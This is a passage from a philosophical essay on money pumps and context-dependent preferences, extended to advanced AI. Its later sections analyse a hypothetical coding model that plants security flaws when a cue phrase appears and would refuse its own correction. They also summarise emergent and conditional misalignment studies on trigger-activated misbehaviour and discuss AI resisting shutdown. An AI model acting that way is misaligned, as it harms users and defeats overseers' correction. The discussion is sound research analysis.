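The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could avoid such losses through resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen thinks we should keep to a plan if it is a reasonable compromise between our earlier and later selves that benefits all of them, but he doesn't claim that we must keep to it just because we once adopted it.

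The nobleman's compromise would be to make neither gift. At both 20 and 60, he prefers this to making both gifts. Ann's compromise would be to decline the lock in the afternoon and the swap in the evening. She would then have R instead of R − $5, which is better by both of her rankings.

Gustafsson's main objection is that resolute people must choose against their own preferences, although those preferences already account for everything they care about. The reason for adopting a plan may also disappear before it is time to carry it out. By Friday evening, Ann has declined the lock and can no longer lose the $5. That possible loss made the compromise attractive, but it no longer gives her a reason to keep the desk. She can now have either the report or the hike, and at home she prefers the hike.

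This is a serious objection, and it may seem even stronger against Ann than against Mr. S, because her plan served a ranking she no longer has. But another of Gustafsson's arguments works only if preferences are constant. Suppose Mr. S plans to refuse all three offers and reaches the last one, where he can swap A for C. Gustafsson asks why he should care about the plan, since he prefers C to A now and already did when he made the plan. That question doesn't apply to Ann, who wanted the report more than the hike when she made her plan and would have objected to the swap even without a plan. Breaking the agreement would frustrate the preference she had at work. Whether that gives her a reason to keep the agreement at home depends on whether people owe anything to their past preferences, and Gustafsson's argument about Mr. S doesn't settle this.

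Gustafsson considers other ways of being resolute, which would change Ann's situation or her preferences:

- Her plan might make her unable to accept the swap. It would then work like a free lock, which wasn't among her options. Gustafsson also doubts that merely adopting a plan takes away anyone's ability to abandon it.
- Her plan might make her prefer the report at home. Gustafsson's answer to this defence of Mr. S, that needing to change his preferences counts against them, applies to Ann only if we already accept that rational people must escape such losses. If changing her ranking would cost her more than $5, she would do better at work to buy the lock.
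- She might care at home about keeping to plans for its own sake. In that case R and H don't describe her outcomes completely, and she might rank "the report, as planned" above "the hike, against the plan" in both places. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a past plan in this way, because the reasons for it no longer apply. A Humean would disagree.

### Wanting to be stable

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) thinks the whole debate has been unclear about what makes a choice successful. Decision theorists usually judge choices by the agent's preferences between outcomes. Thoma argues that we can't explain what is wrong with falling victim to a money pump by this standard. We can explain it if we judge choices by more basic desires, such as a desire for money, because the victim gives up money and gets nothing in return.

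But people with cyclic preferences can avoid that result without giving up the cycle, by acting against a preference at the crucial moment or changing it for a while. If preferences only summarize more basic desires, and more than one summary is acceptable, it is hard to see why either response would be irrational. Thoma concludes that the usual requirements of decision theory apply only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Acting against a preference or changing it temporarily would frustrate that desire.

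Thoma treats temptation as a temporary shift in preferences, which is especially relevant to Ann. Some philosophers argue that people should resist temptation because a strategy of resisting serves their own preferences better. Thoma thinks this argument fails if preferences are the standard, and that it is usually unnecessary if they aren't, because a tempted person's preferences may misrepresent what they more basically want, which gives them an ordinary reason not to follow those preferences.

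If Ann's basic desires are the same everywhere, and being at home only makes her lose sight of how much she wants the report, she should keep the desk. But if her basic desires also change on the way home, they don't favour the same ranking in both places. She wants to keep her $5 wherever she is, though, and she could avoid wasting it by declining the lock and then, just this once, declining the swap. She would have a reason to stop her rankings from ever shifting only if she wanted to be stable, and she might want that at work but not at home.

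### What each view says about Ann

The table applies the views to Ann's two rankings and to what she should do on Friday evening if she has declined the lock and can still swap the desk for the hike.

| | Does the loss show that her rankings are irrational? | Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | No, because at no moment need she make an irrational decision | Take the hike, if she reconsiders at home |
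| Gustafsson's principles | No, because each ranking is coherent and rankings may change | Take the hike |
| Rabinowicz | No, but she has a practical reason to make them agree if she decides separately | Take the hike, unless she settled both choices at work |
| McClennen | No, because she can keep to a compromise | Keep the desk |
| Thoma | No, although shifting is a failure by her own standard if she wants to be stable | Do whatever best serves her more basic desires |

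If it is rational for Ann to take the hike once she is home on Friday evening, and she knows at work that afternoon that she will act rationally, then she should buy the lock.

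## What a capable agent would gain by settling its conflicts

Ann can lose out even without a broker. Suppose she has two free Saturdays to book and can spend each on a report or a hike. On the first Saturday, the report is urgent and the hike is ordinary. On the second, the report can wait, but the hike rarely runs. By her work ranking, the first report is worth 10, the second is worth 2, and the hikes are worth nothing. By her home ranking, the first hike is worth 2, the second is worth 10, and the reports are worth nothing. Both at work and at home, she judges a plan by adding up the values of the two Saturdays.

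| First Saturday | Second Saturday | Value by her work ranking | Value by her home ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | report | 12 | 0 |
| report | hike | 10 | 10 |
| hike | report | 2 | 2 |
| hike | hike | 0 | 12 |

Bookings for the first Saturday open while Ann is at home, so she books the hike. Bookings for the second open while she is at work, so she books the report. The result is worth 2 by each ranking, but a report followed by a hike would have been worth 10 by each. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this loss. At work she will book the second report whatever she did about the first Saturday, so at home she can only choose between totals of 2 and 0 by her home ranking.

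Grace describes a similar waste when two people who want to go to different places keep taking the wheel from each other. They don't get as far in any direction as either would alone. Ann's bookings don't undo each other like this, but she makes each decision in the place where less is at stake. If the first booking had opened at work and the second at home, she would have got the better plan without trying.

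### A binding deal, or one context getting in first

To get the better plan, Ann has to book the first report from home and the second hike from work. At home she will give up the first hike only if she can count on getting the second. But once she has booked the first report, booking the second report too would gain her another 2 by her work ranking. A resolute person would stick to the plan anyway, but Ann could use a contract instead.

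Suppose, at work before either booking opens, she signs a contract to pay a friend a large sum if she books the first report and then fails to book the second hike. At home she now expects a total of 10 if she books the report and 2 if she books the hike, so she books the report. At work the penalty makes her book the second hike. Signing the contract was also worthwhile by her work ranking, because it raised her total from 2 to 10. She never has to act against the ranking she has at the time.

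If she faced the same pair of Saturdays every month, she might not need the contract. Breaking the deal at work would gain her 2 once, but if she then stopped cooperating at home, she would lose 8 in every later month.

A binding plan can also favour one context completely. Suppose Ann can book both Saturdays from home. She will choose two hikes, worth 12 at home and 0 at work. Every other plan is worse by her home ranking, so this isn't a unanimous loss. She has removed the waste by locking in her home ranking at the expense of her work ranking.

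If she could do the same from work, the result would depend on where she got the first chance. If home and work were equally likely to come first, she could expect 6 by each ranking, so in both places she would prefer the deal to taking that chance. But once she is at home and can book both hikes, she no longer has this reason to make a deal.

### Weighted sums and why the weights stay free

Ann could also replace her two rankings with a fixed weighted sum that she uses everywhere:

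V = w × u_work + (1 − w) × u_home

With equal weights, the four plans in the table score 6, 10, 2 and 6, so she books the first report and the second hike wherever she is. The earlier function U distinguished her outcomes by where she made the decision, but V ranks the same outcomes in the same order in both places, so her preferences would no longer shift.

The same plan is best for any w between 1/6 and 5/6. Above that range she would book two reports, and below it she would book two hikes. No value of w makes a hike followed by a report the best plan.

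This is an instance of a general result. Each policy Ann could follow has an expected utility x by her work ranking and y by her home ranking, so we can plot it as a point (x, y). If she can also choose between policies by lottery, she can reach every point on the straight line between any two attainable points, which makes the set of attainable points *convex*. When the set is convex, a policy avoids unanimous loss if and only if it maximizes wx + (1 − w)y for some w from 0 to 1.

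One half of the proof is that a policy that maximizes a weighted sum can't be a unanimous loss. Any policy that was better by both rankings would have a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights are.

For the other half, suppose a policy is at the point (x*, y*) and no attainable point is higher in both coordinates. Then the attainable set doesn't overlap the region above and to the right of (x*, y*). Both are convex, so a straight line through (x*, y*) separates them. The line can't slope upward, or it would cut through that region, so it has the form wx + (1 − w)y = k, with neither weight negative. Every attainable point lies on or below the line, so the policy at (x*, y*) maximizes the weighted sum. With more contexts, there is a weight for each.

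The result doesn't tell Ann which weights to use. Suppose she has only one Saturday, and her utilities are as follows. The third option is a short walk followed by some work on the report.

| | Work utility | Home utility | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4 for work and 0.6 for home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report (R) | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Hike (H) | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Short walk and some work | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

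An agent that gives its two values equal weight chooses the report, but it chooses the hike if it lowers the weight on work to 0.4 and raises the other to 0.6. The choice switches when the weight on work is 5/11. Neither option is worse by both values, and an agent with either pair of weights satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because the scales of Ann's two utility functions are unrelated. We could just as well double the home utilities. Equal weights would then give the report 8 and the hike 10, so Ann would choose the hike.

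The short walk shows why the set has to be convex. Neither the report nor the hike beats the walk on both rankings, yet no weights make the walk the best of the three. If Ann can toss a fair coin between the report and the hike, she gets an expected utility of 7 by her work ranking and 5.5 by her home ranking, so choosing the walk is a unanimous loss. If she can't use a lottery, she could choose the walk without a unanimous loss, even though it doesn't maximize any weighted sum.

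The result also holds when beliefs differ between contexts, as long as we calculate each context's expected utility using that context's beliefs. But the weighted sum may then not be an expected utility under any single set of probabilities.

### Changing course only when both rankings agree

Ann could avoid choosing weights by keeping whatever she has booked unless both rankings favour a change. If she has the desk, she would refuse to swap it for the hike, even when she is at home. The broker couldn't sell her a round trip, and she wouldn't need to buy a lock. Her preference between the report and the hike would be incomplete. She would keep whichever she had, even if offered an extra $5 to switch.

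The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once argued that if an agent has incomplete preferences and nobody can exploit it, we can view it as a committee. Each member, or *subagent*, maximizes its own utility function and can veto any change. His main example was a financial market, which may be impossible to exploit even though no single utility function describes it.

In a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth changed position and argued that such a committee can do better by completing its preferences. Suppose that, for her two Saturdays, Ann has booked the first hike and the second report, and can change only one booking at a time. At home she vetoes giving up the first hike, and at work she vetoes giving up the second report. So she keeps a plan worth 2 by each ranking, although she would accept both changes if they were offered together.

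The essay's own example is about pizza. John and David share one, and they change the topping only if both prefer the new one.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up some of these vetoes.

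Suppose they get one offer per evening. On 30 evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on 60 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If neither vetoes any offer, John gains 90 and David gains nothing. If John still vetoes nothing but David lets each offer of pepperoni through with probability one half, they can expect mushroom on 30 fewer evenings, pepperoni on 30 more, and anchovy as often as before. Each can then expect to gain 30.

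The essay generalizes this to any case where the committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. It argues that some lottery over new preferences will always turn some A into B without changing how often C occurs. When no such case remains, a utility function describes the committee. The essay adds that a third party could earn a fee by arranging the contract. A broker could likewise make money by selling Ann a deal that leaves her better off by both rankings.

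The essay also lists weaknesses in its argument. John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. They look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley, who denies that there are coherence theorems, replied that this short-sightedness causes the loss, not the incomplete preferences. If John and David can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, they can accept the anchovy as a step towards pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, without settling whether anchovy is better than mushroom. If they can't see the second offer coming, they won't know what they missed, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

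But a designer or a training process might have such a reason. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that either could give a short-sighted agent complete preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that this can help in some environments, but whether it does depends on which offers are likely. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. In half of its decisions, it can get an improved version of A only by choosing B first. In the other half, it can get an improved version of B only by choosing A first. If it can't tell which kind of decision it faces, it will miss the improvement half the time, whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or picks at random.

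Thornley's argument seems right about agents who can plan ahead. Following it, Ann would compare whole plans for both Saturdays and switch whenever both rankings favour the new one. She would get from 2 to 10 without any weights. But she couldn't use the argument to decide what to do with a single free Saturday if she hadn't booked anything yet.

### Acting on unsettled values, and refining them

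Isaac Levi, who thought that money pumps impose only a kind of tax on people's preferences, also proposed a way to decide when someone can't settle the weights. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) explain that the person should consider every possible set of weights and rule out any option that isn't best under any of them. If several options remain, the person can use further values to choose among them. Ann would rule out the short walk, and might then choose the report over the hike because the report is harder to postpone. Someone who follows this procedure can make choices that no single utility function fits.

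Levi saw inquiry into one's values as a search for the right weights. London and Mohseni think it can also change the values being weighed, by making them more precise. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first they think that whatever one gains, the other must lose. After reflection, the arborist realizes she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realizes he mainly wants the rind. They can then divide the orange in a way that suits both.

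Reflection helps because an agent values a vague option at an average of its more specific versions. Suppose the arborist values "dividing the orange" at 0 because she could get the part she wants, worth 5, or the other part, worth −5. Once she distinguishes the two, she can try for the better one. London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. They also show that if both players in a zero-sum game refine their values, they will almost certainly find that they can both gain.

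Someone in Ann's position might discover that at work she mainly cares about sending her manager a summary, and at home about getting outside before dark. She could then plan a Saturday that includes both. Ann herself can't benefit from this, since R and H already include everything she cares about. Refining one's values can therefore show that a conflict was smaller than it looked, but some conflicts will remain. London and Mohseni distinguish their results from questions about coherence over time, because their agents only specify more precisely what they already value.

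### Whether advanced AI would settle its conflicts

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system able to improve itself would come to maximize expected utility, because any other way of choosing would leave it vulnerable to losses. Yudkowsky similarly claims that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent, because the process that shapes them would tend to remove visibly wasteful behaviour. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooks completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. A committee whose members have vetoes can avoid cycling through the same options without maximizing any utility function.

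Grace treats coherence as a force that makes some changes more likely, without guaranteeing them. Change can come when an incoherent agent notices its own losses and revises its preferences, when its makers revise them, or when more coherent agents outcompete it.

Grace illustrates the first way with a shopping assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays more than it did at first but can't use the morning classes. As Shah's twitching robot shows, we could invent a utility function that fits these choices. But if the assistant actually wants a good membership at a low price, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

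AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also written mainly by Grace, gives conditions under which this kind of pressure would change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The losses must also motivate the agent to become coherent, because it could instead conclude that losing money is good since each exchange was good. Grace acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. She points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, though AI systems may be able to change much faster.

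The pressure to change a context-dependent preference also depends on what kind it is. Grace imagines a creature that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays, but only ten on other days. If it really cares about the day, its preferences are situated, like Ben's, and it has no internal reason to change them. Its owner might still want to change them, because someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball won't want their AI to buy one for $15 on a Tuesday.

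Reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward, but this doesn't necessarily give an agent a single objective. Levine notes that trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in environments that differ from the ones they trained in. Exact maximization also takes so much computing power that an agent may do better to leave rare conflicts unsettled.

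Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as the models get larger and more capable. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether such preferences carry over to new cases. It used 100 ladders, each with versions of a statement at successive levels, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, higher versions should win more of these comparisons. The results suggest that models are less coherent than the earlier work claimed, and that reasoning matters more for coherence than size does. This fits the idea that capable systems become more coherent when they think through their choices. But the test measures whether related statements have a stable order, so it doesn't show whether a model would settle a conflict between contexts.

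Even if an AI system settled all its conflicts, we couldn't predict its behaviour without knowing how it weighted the conflicting preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar point about the argument that AI systems will resist being shut down because staying on helps them achieve almost any goal. A system may have several goals, and some, such as respecting human preferences, may conflict with staying on. Without assumptions about what the goals are and how much weight each has, we can't conclude that the system is likely to protect itself. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Adam Bales for challenges to representing artificial agents as goal-maximizers.

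### Shard theory's picture of bargaining values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started shard theory, which describes an agent as a collection of *shards*, learned influences on its decisions that are each active only in some contexts. For example, a baby rewarded by the taste of sugar may develop a shard that steers it towards juice when it sees a familiar bottle. Another shard may draw it to interesting adults, so the baby goes back and forth between the two. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced its interview with Pope with the question of whether superhuman AI will look like a ruthless utility maximizer or "more like a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

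According to LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, some shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating. This might explain why people act against their better judgement, and why their values change when they reflect. Such negotiations could lead to a deal like Ann's. But a shard that is inactive in a context can't influence decisions there, so something else has to represent its interests. Ann can make her deal because at home she remembers what she wants at work and can predict what she will do there.

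Some shard theorists expect the shards that plan ahead to gain control over the rest, rather than negotiate with them. For example, a shard that favours health might steer someone away from a sweet shop, so that the shard that favours sweets never becomes active and gradually loses its influence. This is close to what Ann does when she books both hikes from home. The agent has fewer conflicts afterwards, but only because it has lost one of its values.

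Critics object that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a network. Some also expect training on a wide range of tasks to eliminate values that don't help a system earn reward. Others complain that shard theorists haven't given enough attention to how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. Without that account, we can't use the theory to predict whether an AI system would end up with a fair deal between its shards, a takeover by one shard or a lasting conflict.

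*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents the parts of a neural network as probability distributions over outcomes and examines when combining them can make every part strictly better off. This is impossible if there are only two outcomes, or if we combine the distributions by taking a weighted average. It is possible with three or more outcomes if we average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result. Ann's case is different because her rankings are utilities, but the number of outcomes matters there too. With one Saturday and only R and H to choose from, any change that is better by one of her rankings is worse by the other, so she needed a second Saturday to make a deal.

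### Reasons to leave some conflicts unsettled

Some researchers want AI systems to keep certain gaps in their preferences. Thornley has proved, under assumptions that Thorstad sets out, that an agent able to influence its own shutdown button will do so whenever it has a preference about the result. It will keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has no preference about interfering with the button in itself.

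An agent that was exactly indifferent would leave the button alone, but any small advantage on one side would give it a preference. An agent with an incomplete ranking can still lack a preference when one side gains a small advantage, just as an extra $5 wouldn't make Ann change her booking under the veto rule. Thornley therefore proposes using incomplete preferences to keep agents from interfering with the button. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, this protection might disappear, so *Why Not Subagents?* counts its argument as bad news for the proposal. Thorstad worries that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce models' performance.

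*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that AI systems also need to recognize when people's preferences are incomplete. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them but has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look irrational if the system is built to assume complete preferences, even though the person has only failed to rank two options. Fitting a single utility function to the person's answers will settle their conflict with weights they never chose.

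## What a coherent agent could keep

An agent that settles its conflicts doesn't have to behave the same way everywhere. Ben has no conflicts to settle, but he drinks tea at the office and coffee at home. The axioms don't restrict what such preferences are about, so they also allow harmful or pointless ones.

### A bad aim that depends on a cue

Consider an AI model that writes software. It writes sound code unless a request contains a certain phrase, which we can call the cue. When the cue is there, it plants a security flaw. Suppose that this utility function describes what it wants:

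U(sound, no cue) = 4 and U(flawed, no cue) = 0
U(flawed, cue) = 3 and U(sound, cue) = 1

To put the cross-context question to this model, we can ask it what it wants to happen with each kind of request, once with the cue and once without it.

| When we ask | Requests without the cue | Requests with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | sound code | flawed code |
| Cue present | sound code | flawed code |

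The model's answers agree down each column, as Ben's do. They also agree under uncertainty. If the model had to decide now how to write the next program, it would choose flawed code only if it thought the cue was more than two-thirds likely to appear, whether or not the cue was present when it decided.

No money pump works on this model. Suppose a trader plans a finite series of offers, and the model has the full list at the start. It could plan to refuse every offer. It will carry out whichever plan it ranks highest at the start, because its ranking will stay the same at each later step. So it can't end up with an outcome it ranks below the result of refusing everything. It also has no use for a lock like the one Ann bought, because it doesn't predict a change in its ranking.

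Like Ben, the model may also prefer one context to the other. If we add 2 to both utilities for requests with the cue, the model writes the same code as before but now has a reason to make the cue appear, perhaps by suggesting the phrase to users.

### When the ordinary ranking opposes the behaviour

Now suppose the model favours flawed code for these requests only while the cue is present. When the cue is absent, it favours sound code everywhere. This changes only the top-right cell of the table, from "flawed code" to "sound code", and the model then has the same problem as Ann.

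For example, the model might spend a week on a large project with a fixed budget of computing time, and it values computing time in both contexts. Some of the files contain the cue. While working on an ordinary file, the model spends an hour adding a check that blocks security flaws in the other files. When it reaches a file with the cue, it spends an hour removing the check. This leaves the project as it was, with two hours less in the budget. If the model looks ahead, it might instead spend three hours on a check that it can't remove. The only way to get sound code without spending those hours would have been to write sound code when the cue was present.

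The model would have a similar problem even if its ordinary ranking were indifferent to what happens in files with the cue. Suppose it expects to spend three hours planting a flaw when it reaches such a file. To save time, it would spend two hours now to prevent this. It then ends up with sound code and two hours lost, which is worse on both rankings than sound code with no time lost.

If a developer offered to remove the behaviour, the model with conflicting rankings would accept when the cue was absent, and might help remove it. The model that endorses the behaviour would refuse if it could, because the change would make things worse by its own ranking.

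Settling the conflict wouldn't necessarily remove the behaviour either. Suppose both rankings favour sound code in ordinary files, and the model combines them into a weighted sum. If it gave enough weight to the ranking it has when the cue is present, the sum would still favour flaws in files with the cue. The model would then have the same kind of utility function as the first model.

### Misbehaviour that follows a trigger

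Researchers have found real models that misbehave in response to cues. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*, that after this training GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of test questions, and to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

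The follow-up tested ways of preventing emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data. These often removed the bad behaviour on standard tests, but it returned when the prompts resembled the harmful training data.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | The user is bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
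| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation | An instruction to format answers as Python strings | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for purposes such as teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful conversations | An instruction to format answers as Python strings | near 0% | 0.41% |

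Some cues had little to do with the content of the behaviour. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and every example came with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the researchers later asked the models their names in the same format, most rarely or never answered "Hitler" without the instruction but almost always did with it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also produced that answer in a substantial share of cases.

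We can't tell from these results which kind of preference the models have. Each model's answers fit a single function U(x, c), but they also fit two alternating rankings. They might not reflect preferences at all, since a model could have learned to continue certain prompts in a certain way without ranking the outcomes. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so a small cue can bring out a completely different character. If so, we would still need to know what the ordinary character wants the other one to do.

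Evidence from inside a model supports part of this picture. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data drew on a shared pattern of internal activity, already present in the model before that training. When the researchers blocked this pattern during training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to the untouched model, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. This makes it plausible that a cue could switch on an existing character. But a model could also act out that character because a single ranking of its preferences favors doing so whenever the cue appears, so the mechanism doesn't settle whether the model endorses the result.

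We could try asking the model. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as significantly more harmful than either the original model or versions trained back to good behaviour did. So models can report something about how they behave. But a model can report a behaviour without endorsing it, just as Ann can predict at work that she will choose the hike even though she doesn't want to choose it.

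Asking the question might also trigger the behaviour we want to ask about. If the word "fish" is the cue, we can't ask a model what it wants to happen in conversations about fish without using the cue. It would be better to let the model make a choice that affects those conversations without naming them. For instance, we could show it examples of how two numbered filters change the answers to a numbered set of prompts, then ask which filter to install. We would then repeat the choice with the cue present. If the model picked the same filter both times, this would be some evidence of a single ranking, provided it wasn't trying to mislead us.

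### Conflicts that never meet

An agent can also keep two rankings that really do conflict, if the contexts share nothing that both rankings affect. Separate runs of one AI model may meet this condition. For example, a run that drafts a news article and one that drafts a video script may share no memory, money or unfinished work.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million choices by five language models to see how their preferences change with context. Earlier tests had mostly varied things like the wording of a question. This study made the same questions part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked broad categories of outcomes in much the same order whatever the task, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives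 in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. The paper concludes that a model has a "context-indexed family of stances" instead of one fixed set of values.

This may be less of a conflict than it seems, because a model writing a script may choose what suits a script. If it would make the same choice for the script while writing a news article, its preferences are situated. But suppose the model's priorities really do differ between the two runs, so that it values one malaria treatment as much as two vaccinations in the news run and as much as five in the script run.

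If the runs manage the same charity budget, a trader can profit from the difference. Suppose the charity has one treatment and four vaccinations to give out. The news run swaps the treatment for three vaccinations, leaving the charity with seven. The script run then swaps four of them for a treatment. The charity now has one treatment and three vaccinations, so it has lost a vaccination that both runs valued.

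With separate budgets, the trader can't do this, but there can still be a loss. Suppose the news run can pay for either one treatment or three vaccinations, and the script run for either one treatment or four vaccinations. The news run chooses the vaccinations and the script run chooses the treatment, so together they buy one treatment and three vaccinations. If each had made the other choice, they would have bought one treatment and four vaccinations, which is better by both rankings. The conflict is harmless only if each run also cares about nothing that the other affects, for example because each cares only about the text it is writing.

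Even where there is a loss, neither run can prevent it alone. By its own ranking, each does best to choose as it did, whatever the other does. They would need a way to make a deal, so whoever designs or trains the model is under pressure to settle the conflict. With a shared memory or budget, the runs could bargain, but traders could also exploit them.

One could object that a money pump only has to be possible to show irrationality. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson acknowledges that even this is a substantial assumption, because some outcomes may be unable to follow each other in the order a pump needs. Two runs that are separate today could usually be connected, so their separation is a weak defence against the charge of irrationality. But the charge depends on a fixed ranking, and these runs have different rankings. Whether the runs are ever connected matters a great deal for predicting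 whether the model will change.

### Conflicts that cost less than their removal

Some conflicts between rankings lose an agent money but aren't worth removing. If an agent expects to face n costly situations and to lose L in each, it saves money by removing the conflict only if nL is greater than the cost of doing so. Suppose Ann meets the broker twice a year and pays $5 for the lock each time. Over ten years she will lose $100. If bringing her rankings into line would cost $200, she does better to keep paying for the lock.

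This calculation would change if the broker learned that Ann would pay almost $40 for the lock and raised the price, because she would then lose almost $800 over the same period. An AI model may also face the same situation far more often than a person does. If one conversation in 100,000 led to a $5 loss, Ann might never have such a conversation, but a model with ten million conversations a day would lose about $500 daily.

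Removing a conflict between preferences has drawbacks beyond the expense of the procedure. If Ann gave up her home ranking, she would lose hikes that she now values at home, and she would weigh that loss differently in the two places. Retraining a model can unintentionally change its other behaviour. So even a very capable agent could reasonably leave some conflicts in place.

### Whether rationality rules out arbitrary preferences

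The best argument for expecting less to survive doesn't rely on losses. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one reading of the example, from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which his preferences change at midnight. He happily schedules an agonizing operation for Tuesday and regrets it as soon as Tuesday arrives. His earlier and later preferences then conflict, as Ann's two rankings do.

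But suppose he stays indifferent on Tuesday too, even during the operation. He now has one stable ranking, and no trader can exploit it. He would still choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on a Wednesday, and many people would call this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer one pain to another.

Broome and Gustafsson require indifference between outcomes that differ only in irrelevant ways, which supports this verdict. If the cue, a phrase in the request, is as irrelevant as the day of the week, the software model must be indifferent to it, so U(sound, cue) must equal U(sound, no cue) and U(flawed, cue) must equal U(flawed, no cue). The model's preferences can't satisfy both equations, because it ranks flawed code above sound code with the cue and below it without. Its preferences are then irrational, although they satisfy every axiom when we count the cue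 as part of the outcome.

This argument would apply even to an agent that no one could exploit, but it rules out less than we might hope. The model could satisfy the requirement by writing either sound code everywhere or flawed code everywhere. To exclude the second option, we would have to claim that rational agents must care about the harm they do, and a ban on arbitrary distinctions doesn't imply that. The argument also wouldn't apply to a model that planted flaws only when nobody was likely to check, because being caught affects whether its plan succeeds.

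A Humean would reject the requirement of indifference itself. Hume allowed that a desire may rest on a false belief, but in a passage Mamou quotes, he held that even then it is "not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgement". Moderate Humeans, as Broome describes them, also criticize people who choose means that don't serve their ends. A Humean could therefore fault the software model if it planted flaws only because it mistook the phrase for a sign that the user was running a security exercise. Correcting that mistake would change its behaviour. A Humean would have nothing to correct if the model cared about the phrase for its own sake.

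Gustafsson acknowledges that such a requirement departs from a purely formal decision theory, and saying which differences count is as hard here as it was with Maurice. Ben's preference for tea at the office seems acceptable, but if he can't say what the office adds, his preference is hard to distinguish from one about Tuesdays. This difficulty means that we can't derive the restriction from coherence. Some differences may still be irrelevant, though, and the Tuesday case remains a serious problem for Humeans.

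Whether such preferences are irrational is also a separate question from whether a highly capable agent could have them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a system could be excellent at prediction and planning and still care about an arbitrary phrase. Broome could accept this and call the system irrational. To predict that it would drop the preference, we would also have to assume that capable agents recognize which differences are irrelevant and that this recognition changes what they want. Someone who thinks that reasons don't depend on desires may find it plausible that capable agents would recognize this, but it doesn't follow that their preferences would change. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible,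 so we can't infer from it how likely training is to produce this one.

### Other pressures on a coherent agent

An agent could give up an arbitrary preference for reasons unrelated to coherence. For example, it might like simple principles and drop its exception for one phrase because it finds the exception ugly. An agent that didn't care about simplicity would lose nothing by keeping the exception. A taste for simplicity also doesn't favour good behaviour, since "always write flawed code" is as simple as "always write sound code".

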